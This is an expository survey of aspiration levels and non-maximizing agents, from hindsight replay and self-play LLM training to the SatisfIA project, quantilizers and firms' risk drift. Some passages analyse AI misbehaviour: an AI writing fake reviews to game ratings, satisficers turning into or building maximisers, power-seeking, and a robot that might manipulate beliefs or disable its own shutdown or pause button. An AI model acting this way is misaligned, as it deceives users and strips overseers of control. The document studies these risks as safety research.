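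The meaning of a label can also change. Quark, a method that Ximing Lu and colleagues published in 2022, sorts texts by score into equal-sized bands and gives each band a label. The model always writes new texts under the top label, and the program scores them, adds them to the collection and sorts everything again. As the texts improve, the score needed for the top band rises, so a text that was in it can fall into a lower one.

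## Goal-conditioned policies and agents that choose their goals

A user gives a goal-conditioned policy a target state to reach rather than a threshold to meet. The target might be a spot on a table where a robot arm should put a box, and the user can choose another spot for the next episode.

No robot can place a box on an exact point, so the designer has to decide how close is close enough. If *g* is the goal position and *x* is where the box ends up, the success test is

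|*x* − *g*| ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The user chooses *g* for each episode, but the aspiration level is ε, which the designer usually fixes before training. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They counted an episode as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal when the arm pushed or lifted a box, and within 20 cm when it slid a puck to a place beyond its reach.

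### What a looser tolerance teaches

The robot received a reward of −1 for every step the object was outside the tolerance, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and the robot can move the box in two ways. A quick shove leaves it 5 cm from the goal after 5 steps. A careful push brings it within 7 cm after 15 steps and within 2 cm after 20.

With a tolerance of 7 cm, the shove has a return of −5 and the careful push −15, so the robot learns to shove. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the shove never succeeds and has a return of −50, while the careful push has −20, so the robot learns to push carefully. A user who later needs precision cannot get it by giving the first robot a different goal, because its training gave no extra reward for getting closer than 7 cm.

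A loose tolerance can also make a useless policy look competent. In the pushing task, the box and its goal were placed at random in a 30 cm square. By chance, they would be within the 7 cm tolerance of each other about 14% of the time. With a 20 cm tolerance, this would happen 70% of the time, so a robot that never moved would usually succeed. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded starting positions that already met the goal.

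They also tried rewards based on the distance to the goal, which seem not to need a tolerance, but the robot failed all three tasks. Such rewards penalise every push in the wrong direction, and in some runs the robot learned not to touch the box.

### Storing a miss as a success

The simple success test has its own drawback, because an untrained agent almost never passes it. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated this with a row of switches that the agent had to set to a particular pattern, flipping one switch at a time. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts by flipping at random will almost never succeed. A standard algorithm could handle no more than 13 switches.

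Hindsight experience replay also learns from results the agent did not intend. Suppose a robot tries to push a box to position 10 and the box stops at 7. The method stores the episode twice, once as a failure to reach 10 and once as a success at reaching 7. Every episode then contains an example of how to reach some position.

With this change, the algorithm could handle 50 switches. The robot arm had failed at all three tasks without it, but learned them almost perfectly when the extra goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after the researchers retrained it with small errors added to the observed positions. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still describes the method as the most common form of goal relabelling.

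Hindsight replay keeps the original standard when it relabels a result. Relabelling still resembles lowering an aspiration level after the fact, since a result that failed by the original standard becomes a success by a new one. But the new label is only a true statement about which actions lead to 7. The failure at 10 stays in the memory, the tolerance doesn't change, and when a user asks for 10, the policy still aims for 10. Under the moving-average rule with an α of 1, by contrast, the robot's level would drop from 10 to 7, and another 7 would meet it.

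The relabelled record can still mislead if chance affected the outcome. If the box stopped at 7 only because someone bumped the table, the method credits the push with a success it did not cause, much as return conditioning can treat a lucky gamble as a good action.

Relabelling also helps little when the real goals are far from anything the agent reaches. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance. A robot that never gets past position 7 may become very good at reaching every position up to 7 and still fail to reach 10.

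### Goals of intermediate difficulty

An agent that can pursue many goals may learn faster if it practises the right ones first. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had their agent train on the goals *g* for which

0.1 ≤ *P*(*g*) ≤ 0.9,

where *P*(*g*) is the agent's current probability of reaching *g* within the time limit. An agent learns almost nothing from goals it never reaches, and has little left to learn from those it nearly always reaches.

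The band of success chances stays the same throughout training, but the goals inside it get harder. Suppose an agent always reaches a goal at its starting point, never reaches one 10 metres away, and its chance of success falls evenly in between. The band then contains goals between 1 and 9 metres away. If practice extends the agent's range to 20 metres, the band contains goals between 2 and 18 metres away. The chance of reaching a goal at 1.5 metres rises from 85% to 92.5%, so that goal drops out of the band, and the chance of reaching one at 12 metres rises from zero to 40%, so that goal enters it.

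The rule also works in reverse. If the agent damaged a leg and its range shrank back to 10 metres, the band would return to the nearer goals without anyone deciding to expect less. But Florensa and colleagues judged the agent by its coverage, meaning its average success rate over all the goals they wanted it to reach, and that would fall.

The agent cannot calculate *P*(*g*) for every possible goal, so one neural network proposes goals and a second learns to recognise those inside the band. Only about 20% of the proposed goals were inside it, but this was enough for the agent to learn. In a maze with several paths, coverage rose from 1.4% after one round of training to 53% after ten and 98% after a hundred. With a simulated four-legged robot, the method learned faster than choosing goals at random and faster than a version without the band. Any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit over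 0.75 gave much the same result.

However, *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) found that both its own way of choosing goals and plain hindsight replay did significantly better than this method with the four-legged robot.

Florensa and colleagues assume that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy reaches it reliably. When this assumption fails, an agent that chooses goals within the band can get stuck practising one it can't improve at. For example, an agent that has to guess a coin toss succeeds half the time however long it practises, so the task stays in the middle of the band. The agent can't tell from a 50% success rate alone whether a task is at the edge of its ability or offers nothing to learn.

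### A goal setter and a solver

A second agent can choose the goals instead. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2017) introduced asymmetric self-play, in which an agent called Alice moves around and stops somewhere, and an agent called Bob has to reach the same state from the same starting point. Bob earns a reward for reaching it, and Alice earns one when he fails. In the paper's simplest test, a hallway, Alice set easy problems at first because she moved at random, then harder ones as Bob improved.

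Bob knows the goal is feasible because Alice has already reached it, whereas the manager in Selten's theory has to trust a department's claim that a goal is feasible. Bob can also learn from Alice's route when he fails. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) adds that a designer can penalise Alice for undesirable goals.

By the formulas in *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022), Bob succeeds if he ends up less than the tolerance ε from the goal, and Alice earns her reward if he doesn't. If the designer doubles ε, Bob succeeds more often without becoming more skilled, and Alice has to look for harder goals. Together, the agents can change how difficult the goals are, but neither can change the tolerance that defines success.

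### Language models that write their own tasks

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models, which can write their own exercises. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to invent programming puzzles and solve them. In one kind of puzzle, the model writes a short program and an input, then predicts the output. The model controls how hard the puzzle is, but the computer checks its answer by running the program.

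For each puzzle it writes, the model earns 1 minus its success rate at solving that puzzle, or nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. A puzzle it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves in four of eight earns 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest puzzles that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

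The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on human-written coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 points. Models trained this way also scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of human examples. Zhao and colleagues noticed that one model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which the reward did not discourage because running a program checks only the answer.

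Most mathematics questions come without a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the learner replace it. Two copies of a model take the roles of challenger and solver. The solver answers each of the challenger's questions ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

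1 − 2·|*p* − ½|.

This value is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten do. The solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven answers agreed. The rule is similar to Florensa and colleagues' band, but it uses agreement instead of success. If the solver gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the question therefore scores 0 and is left out of training.

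R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but the score dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. A smaller model started to decline after a single round.

Huang and colleagues also checked the questions with a stronger model, GPT-4o. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's, so they concluded that the questions were getting harder. The share of majority answers that were correct also fell, from 79% to 63%, so the solver increasingly trained on wrong answers.

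### Questions that only look hard

A fall in the solver's score can also mean that the questions are getting worse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share that made sense fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or unclear definitions.

The filter made this problem worse, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove such questions, because a bad question tends to produce very scattered answers. But suppose 60 of 100 questions are valid, and the filter keeps 30% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones, because answers to invalid questions are more often split. It then keeps 18 valid questions and 24 invalid ones, so the invalid share rises from 40% to 57%. An ambiguous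 question, like the coin toss, can stay in the middle of the band forever.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harmed training. They trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first model scored 46.5 on mathematics tests and the second scored 49.9. Invalid questions therefore explain part of the decline, though not necessarily all of it.

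The challenger's questions were also repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition but compares only the questions' wording, so it sorted variants of the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues' own method trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses an unchanging copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. After ten rounds, its score had risen by 5.8 points, while R-Zero's had fallen by 11.6. The improved system learned to recognise invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled, so its standard of validity came from outside the system.

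### A learner that grades itself

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two things a self-training model can control: the tasks it trains on and how it grades its answers. Their model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice. In some, the model earned a reward for correct predictions, and in others for predictions that matched its other attempts.

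The table shows the accuracy after training. The last column is for a much simpler programming language in which every program has exactly one answer.

| Tasks admitted | Reward for | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 14% | 53% |
| Only those that pass the filter | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| Only those that pass the filter | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
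| All | Correct answers | 0.2% | 50% |
| All | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter, even a model that graded its answers by how well they agreed with each other learned almost as much as one graded against the true answers. Without the filter, the self-graded Python model soon scored close to perfect on its own measure because its answers nearly always agreed, but they were also nearly always wrong.

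True answers did not prevent the unfiltered Python model's decline either, because the model filled its training set with programs whose output varied from run to run. Such programs cannot exist in the simple language, where the model with true answers roughly held its level. The test in that language had only 150 questions, so chance could explain the small gains in the last column, but not the fall to 18%.

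Giving the true answers only to the task-setting part of the model made the problem worse. That part produced clean, well-structured puzzles, and the self-graded solver reached false agreement on them even sooner.

Pu and colleagues then let some of the bad tasks through the self-graded model's filter. With 5% admitted, the gap between the model's agreement and its true accuracy in training grew from 16 to 44 percentage points, but its test score hardly changed. With 40% admitted, its accuracy on the task it was training for fell to 0.4%, but its average over several kinds of test stayed slightly above the starting value, so that average alone would not have revealed the drop.

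### Anchors outside the learner

A band of success rates is relative to the learner, so staying inside it doesn't show that the learner has improved. A model that solves half of the tasks it sets itself in both the first round and the tenth may have become much better and moved on to much harder tasks, or it may be no better and setting vaguer ones. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure that the learner cannot change.

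A reliable grader is one such anchor, but it does not ensure that the tasks are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so false proofs were rejected. But when the model that wrote the practice theorems was rewarded based only on how often the solver succeeded, the theorems became long and convoluted. Over 80% had conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or", and they did not help with the problems the researchers wanted to solve.

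Bailey and colleagues therefore tied the practice to a fixed list of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the task writer had to produce a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, which they did not train during self-play, scored how relevant and clear the new theorem was. They wrote the instructions for this judge after reading many practice theorems and noting their flaws.

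After 200 rounds of training, a model with 7 billion parameters had proved more of the theorems on the list than a model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made eight attempts at each theorem in every round and trained on its successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same list is a fairer comparison, and its estimated long-run success rate was 7% lower.

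Other systems take their anchor from existing material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, which draws questions and answers from documents. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the task writer receives up to five outside examples at a time. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), the model trains only on data it generates, and natural data serve only as a test. Its predictions of natural data improved steadily with more computing power. This improvement could be measured because the model had no influence over the test.

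Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or code, where an answer is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues say their method is difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue, which have no clear test of correctness. Even where a test exists, a strict filter can stall training. Late in Pu and colleagues' most strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of the model's proposals entered its training set, and it stopped improving because it had run out of new tasks. Admitting some bad proposals did not help, so the researchers suggest adding tasks from outside.

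## Designs that hold the target fixed

Another way to anchor an agent's standard is to fix its goal in advance and let the agent decide only how to reach it. The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents of this kind. The user names a measurable quantity, and the agent must keep its total, on average, at a given value or within a given range. In one of the project's examples, a system that manages the climate would aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of temperature and GDP.

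### Why "at least" is not enough

The project's argument starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure usually stops being a good measure once people or programs aim for it. Suppose a program runs a hotel's guest services, and the owner judges it by the average guest rating. Honest service can bring the rating to between 2 and 4.5, depending on its quality, but fake reviews bring it to 5, so a program that maximises the rating will write them.

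A threshold doesn't prevent this, because a rating of 5 also satisfies an owner who asks for at least 4. If the owner asks for an average of exactly 4, the campaign that leads to a 5 no longer works, but the program could still write fake reviews that average 4.

Heitzig's group combines the target with separate safety criteria. Usually only one policy, or a few, will maximise a quantity, but a great many will meet a target such as an average of 4, so the agent can choose a safer policy from among them.

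### The algorithm

The project explains its basic method in a series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. For each action, the agent's world model gives the probability of each possible next state and the resulting change in the quantity. The number of states is finite, and the agent can never return to an earlier one.

The agent first works backwards from the end of the task, much as the house seller did, to find the lowest and highest totals it could achieve on average. It could then meet any target between these two, on average, by tossing a weighted coin at the start and either maximising or minimising throughout. But an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might then toss a coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

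To avoid such extremes, the agent follows five steps each time it has to act:

1. For each action, it finds the lowest and highest totals it could still average after taking that action.
2. It clips its current level to each of these intervals. A level inside the interval stays the same, and a level outside moves to the nearer end.
3. It picks an under-achieving action, whose clipped level is no higher than the current level, and an over-achieving one, whose clipped level is no lower.
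4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their clipped levels average out to the current level.
5. It takes the chosen action, observes the new state and rescales its level to the totals that are now possible.

If *e* is the current level, and *e*₋ and *e*₊ are the clipped levels of the two actions, the probability of taking the over-achieving action is

*p* = (*e* − *e*₋)/(*e*₊ − *e*₋).

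If both clipped levels equal *e*, any probability works. Rescaling preserves the level's relative position, so a level a quarter of the way up the action's interval will be a quarter of the way up the new state's interval.

### Shopping for apples

The project illustrates the algorithm with a household robot that buys apples. The market sells them in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. It can walk to the market, take the bus or stay at home. Walking always gets it there, but the bus has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, and if it is late the robot returns with nothing. The table shows what happens when the robot's target is an average of 2.5 apples.

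| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Level after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one, it walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6. When it walks, it arrives with a level of 3 and buys one pack, so it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

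Now suppose the robot picks the bus as the over-achieving action. The clipped level for the bus is exactly 2.5, so the robot takes the bus for certain. This level is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where it can buy 3 or 6 apples, its new level is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, and it buys the second pack with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, its level is 0. Its average level is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

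The two plans have the same average but different risks. With the first, the robot brings home three apples with probability 5/6 and otherwise none. With the bus, it brings home none with probability 1/3, three with probability 1/2 and six with probability 1/6, so the standard deviation is almost twice as large.

The household never brings home 2.5 apples from a single trip, but this matters little if it shops every week. In the project's version of the story, the household eats 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve, so with *x* apples left it sets the target at 21 + (5 − *x*). If one trip falls three apples short, the next target is three higher.

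### Why the average comes out right

The proof also works backwards from the end of the task, where nothing is left to collect, so the level is 0 and the agent meets it. Suppose the agent meets its level, on average, from every state that could come next.

An action's lowest total is the average, over the possible next states, of what the agent collects on the way plus that state's lowest total. Its highest total is calculated the same way. If the level in every next state is the same fraction of the way from lowest to highest, the same average taken over those levels is that fraction of the way up the action's own interval. For the bus, the lowest totals average 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the highest average 2/3 × 6 = 4, so a level a quarter of the way up is 2.5, whether calculated from the next states' levels or from the action's interval.

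The agent therefore meets the clipped level of whichever action it takes, and the random choice between two actions makes these levels average to its current level. If the world model is correct and the target was feasible at the start, repeating this argument back to the first state shows that the expected total equals the original target.

Clipping reduces the variation, although this result holds without it. Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. With clipping, if it buys none on the first day, its level stays at 1 and it buys one on the second. If it instead rescaled its level to each action's interval, it would buy an apple with probability one half on each day. It would still average one apple, but half the time it would end up with none or two.

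### A level that moves without drifting

The robot's level starts at 2.5 and becomes either 3.75 or 0, depending on the bus. The original goal doesn't drift, because these changes cancel out on average: 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5. At every step, what the agent has collected plus its current level still averages 2.5. The moving-average rule, by contrast, lowers the level after a bad result, and the level recovers only if better results follow.

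The method also differs from subtracting each reward from the target, as a Decision Transformer does. Suppose the target is 10 and the first reward is either 15 or 1, with equal probability. Subtraction leaves the agent with −5 or 9 to collect. It can't give back the extra 5, but it can collect the 9, so it ends with a total of 15 or 10, an average of 12.5. To average 10, it would have to end with a total of only 5 when the first reward is 1.

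Which is better depends on why the user chose 10. A household that shops every week may care only about the average. But someone who needs ten apples for a party would rather have 15 or 10 than 15 or 5. An agent that keeps the average at 10 would deliberately leave some parties short to balance others that had too many apples.

### Ranges and several goals

A user can also give a range, such as 19 to 23 apples. The agent carries both ends of the range from step to step, and the proof guarantees that the average total falls inside it. A range allows more policies than an exact value does. If the upper end is the highest feasible total, the goal is a threshold at the lower end.

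Dima and colleagues, whose fruit-buying example combined a target with a threshold, extended the method to any number of goal variables. With one variable, the agent needs two reference policies, one that averages below the target and one above it. With two variables, it needs three policies whose average results form a triangle around the target.

For example, suppose the target is 6 apples for 4 euros. One reference policy buys nothing, one buys 12 apples for 6 euros, and one buys 12 for 12 euros. The target is inside the triangle formed by these three outcomes, because following the policies with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 would meet it on average. The agent uses the triangle to check that its goal is still feasible as it acts, rather than to pick one of the three policies at random at the start.

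At each step, the agent freely picks one action, finds others that would correct the average, and makes the first action as likely as the goal allows. The calculation remains manageable because preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in random test environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of goal variables.

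Goal variables can also be probabilities. A user could ask a delivery robot to arrive on time with a probability of at least 95% and to keep the probability of damaging something to at most 1%.

### Choosing among acceptable actions

Safety criteria guide the agent's free choice of actions, but simple criteria can fail. In another of the project's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The moderate solution would be to collect two a day.

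Under one criterion, the agent tries to keep its level near the middle of what is still feasible. It harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rests. Under another, the agent tries to avoid extreme actions at each step. It does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and then has to harvest six on each of the last two. Both criteria lead to extreme actions because neither involves looking ahead.

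Dima and colleagues therefore suggest criteria that look ahead. One of them, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. In a world without chance, this is the natural logarithm of the number of courses of action open to the agent. If a workshop offers 3 courses and a control room offers 1,000, the agent's disordering potential is 1.1 in the workshop and 6.9 in the control room, so an agent that favors low disordering potential would tend to stay out of the control room.

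This criterion requires no knowledge of human values, so it is widely applicable but crude. For example, a shelf of books that the agent could arrange in 1,000 ways has a higher disordering potential than a two-position switch, even if one position floods a valley.

Another criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any such criterion, because a safety measure can be wrong just as a goal can. Their agent makes actions with worse safety scores less likely instead of always taking the one with the best score. They did not test how much harm these criteria would prevent.

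### Learning the values by experience

The project first tried to build such agents with reinforcement learning. In 2023, an intern working with Heitzig adapted Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the expected return from each action, and DQN, a version that uses a neural network.

In the simplest design, the agent aimed at every step for a return that was a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. It maximised return at λ = 1 and minimised it at λ = 0. In a repeated bandit task, the return rose linearly with λ, so a user could calculate which λ would produce a given return. This calculation failed in other tasks. In one example, the agent reached a rewarding state with probability λ and then collected 20λ there on average, for an expected return of 20λ². Setting λ to a half therefore gave 5, not the 10 that a linear relationship would give.

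The next design rescaled a target return after each step. It was less stable than simple subtraction because it needed accurate values, whereas a maximiser only needs to rank its actions correctly. If two actions have returns of 10 and 4 but the agent estimates them at 5 and 2, a maximiser still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 5 should take the better action one time in six to average 5, but it expects a return of exactly 5 from that action, so it always takes it and gets 10.

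Something similar happened in the bandit task. Early in training, the agents underestimated their returns, chose the most rewarding actions and overshot the target. Later they learned to bring the average down to the target by avoiding rewards toward the end of each episode, so they met the goal by going from one extreme to the other.

A third design used two bounding policies, trained separately, and kept the agent between them. After 100,000 training steps, these policies had settled but their estimated returns were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling worked as well as subtraction in the bandit task and in a simulated boat race. The design did poorly when the agent had to cross an empty grid, possibly because the two bounding policies had learned about different parts of the grid.

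Heitzig then turned to planning with a given world model. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary results suggesting that learning can work with a single goal variable.

### Building a maximiser

A modest goal may not restrain the behaviour of an agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. A maximiser's expected result is at least as high as a satisficer's, and rewriting itself may be simpler for the agent than working out a complicated plan.

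A commenter on the post gave the example of a game show contestant who needs an average of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether the contestant gets 8 paperclips or an offer of 9, and anyone who refuses the 9 gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 for 10, so it can expect 9. To meet its threshold, the satisficer has to become a maximiser before the game starts.

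Another commenter replied that a satisficer could choose its whole strategy in advance, including the refusal, without rewriting itself. The agent would still behave like a maximiser. Participants also suggested that a satisficer might build a maximising helper, which might carry on after the satisficer had met its goal.

An upper limit removes much of this incentive. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes an agent that must keep its expected result between two bounds. Such an agent will generally not turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser might exceed the upper bound. With bounds of 8.4 and 8.6, the contestant has no reason to become a maximiser. With bounds of 8.9 and 9.1, it still has to play like one, because 9 is the best feasible average.

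The upper limit applies only to the quantity in the goal. An agent that must deliver ten apples on average could still build a helper that maximises something else, such as control over the roads to the market. Heitzig's group acknowledges the problem of agents causing others to maximise, but has left it out of the project for now.

There is also a more general argument that modest goals can lead to power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that an agent can have this tendency without maximising if its choices are retargetable, meaning that a different goal can redirect them toward different outcomes. Power keeps many outcomes within reach, so it is useful for most goals. A post about the result lists satisficers among the designs it covers.

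Unlike these satisficers, SatisfIA's agents use explicit safety criteria to choose among acceptable plans. Dima and colleagues loosely relate one criterion, disordering potential, to power-seeking, since an agent that avoids it will tend to avoid positions of great influence. It is not yet clear whether this criterion is strong enough.

### Mixtures, extremes and wrong models

A fixed average still permits mixtures of extremes, like the shopper's coin toss between no fruit and twenty pieces. Armstrong's *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017) adds that even limits on both sides allow a random mix of an extreme policy and an inefficient one. The hotel program could average a rating of exactly 4 by running its fake-review campaign with probability 2/3 and otherwise providing service that earns a 2.

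Dima and colleagues suggest a partial answer, preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low. The mixture of 5s and 2s has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while steady service rated 4 has none. But low variance is only a preference, and the guarantee covers only the average, so a user who cannot tolerate a rare disaster needs a separate limit on its probability.

Another weakness is that the basic algorithm has to work out how to maximise and minimise the quantity before it can choose anything in between. The program therefore contains the two extreme plans it was designed to avoid, and an error that set its relative level to 1 would make it carry out the maximising one. The agent also has to maximise or minimise from the next step on when neither of its two candidate actions has an interval that contains the current level. For instance, the robot that walks to the market with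 a level of 3 must buy the minimum once it arrives.

The project suggests using more moderate reference policies, although this narrows the range of feasible targets. With reference policies that average 1 and 5 apples instead of 0 and 6, the robot could not accept a target of 5.5.

The guarantee depends most on the world model. Suppose the bus arrives on time only half the time, but the model's probability is two-thirds. The robot that always takes the bus then averages 1/2 × 3.75 ≈ 1.9 apples instead of 2.5. It can't detect the error from its aspiration levels, because returning with nothing is one of the results it planned for. The household may notice its stock running low, but only because it counts the apples itself.

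### Quantilizers

A related design, the quantilizer, limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour instead of fixing its result. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers. It gives the example of a program that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal even if it causes a crash.

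A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the ones people usually take. It ranks them by expected return and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if one in 10,000 ordinary trading plans would cause a crash, at most one in 100 of the plans the quantilizer picks would. *When to use quantilization* explains that, for a given limit on how many times more likely any action can become, quantilizing achieves the highest return.

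This protection needs no list of possible harms, but it requires a base distribution in which serious harm is very rare. The return a quantilizer achieves also depends on that distribution, whereas SatisfIA's user chooses the result directly. Both approaches treat randomness as helpful. Dima and colleagues note that a random choice among adequate actions is very unlikely to pick one that is special in a harmful way.

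### Softly maximising human power

Heitzig has since explored a different kind of goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. One of the SatisfIA project's working assumptions was that no advanced agent should maximise any function of the state of the world, but this robot pursues such a function, though only softly.

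The robot estimates the probability *V* that a person could reach each possible goal, and measures that person's power as

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*²,

where the sum runs over all the goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2 = 1. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has four goals with a probability of 1/2 each. The sum is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the power is 0. The robot therefore has a reason to make people's choices more reliable.

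The robot gives more weight to people who have little power when it combines the power of several people. Under the formula, taking away one person's last choice between two options lowers the combined value more than giving any amount of power to someone who already has such a choice could raise it.

"Softly" means that better actions are more likely but not certain. In the robot's test, an action that scored twice as badly as another was 32 times less likely. Heitzig and Potham chose this partly because their measure may leave out aspects of power, and strict maximisation could drive those to very bad levels.

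An experiment tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot did not know what the goal was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without a specified task, but the experiment involved only one simulated person.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations is less reassuring. The robot might manipulate people's beliefs about one another if false beliefs helped them achieve more. It could acquire more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, since it could not help anyone once destroyed, and it might even disable a pause button if it judged itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to look for further faults,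 including errors in the world model that make people seem more powerful than they are.

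## Whether drift erodes safety in people and organisations

A firm can compare its profit with an aspiration level every month, but it cannot observe a small risk of disaster in the same way. If the chance of an accident is 2% a month, the firm has a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of going 50 months without one. With a monthly risk of 1% that chance is 61%, and with 4% it is 13%, so 50 accident-free months are compatible with very different risks. To rule out a monthly risk of 2% with 95% confidence, the firm would need 149 months without an accident, or more than 12 years.

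Good results can also lead a firm to take more risk. Suppose its monthly risk of an accident starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every safe month. The firm has about a 75% chance of getting through the first 20 months without an accident. If it does, its risk for the next month is 2.5%, which is five times the starting level and higher than in any month of its accident-free record.

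### Investing until a crisis comes

Selten and colleagues studied this problem in the laboratory. Each participant ran a financial institution for up to 60 periods, starting with 100 units of its own capital. In every period the participant could borrow at 3.5% interest and invest in safer projects (A), which paid 11%, or riskier ones (B), which paid 25%. In a normal period, defaults wiped out about 6% of the money in A and 14% in B. In a crisis, which came without warning, default rates were several times higher. A participant whose losses exceeded the institution's capital went bankrupt, had to stop, and was paid for only a quarter of the total profit.

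The table shows the average profit from four simple strategies, using the crisis default rates from one of these experiments (19.6% for A and 61% for B).

| Strategy | Normal period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in A, no borrowing | 4.3 | −10.8 |
| 100 in B, no borrowing | 7.5 | −51.3 |
| 400 in A, 300 of it borrowed | 6.9 | −53.5 |
| 400 in B, 300 of it borrowed | 19.5 | −215.5 |

The last strategy earns by far the most until the first crisis, which bankrupts the institution. The probability of a crisis was zero for the first four periods, then rose from 2.6% in period 5 to 7.7% in period 60, so on average about 41% of participants would see no crisis in the first 30 periods. Participants knew only that they would almost certainly face at least one crisis and probably no more than two.

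Selten's *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung* compared two groups of 68 economics students. One group entered the amounts to borrow and invest directly. The other chose goal variables, such as profit or the highest default rates the institution could survive, and set an aspiration level for each. Selten measured risk exposure by the average result a participant's investments would have in a crisis. Before the first crisis, the students who entered amounts directly tended to take more and more risk, while those who set goals kept their risk roughly constant. The difference between the trends was statistically significant.

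In *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) attributed the rising risk to intuitive learning. When nothing bad happens, people take more risk without realising that they have learned nothing about crises. Selten thought that having to set goals makes people notice this.

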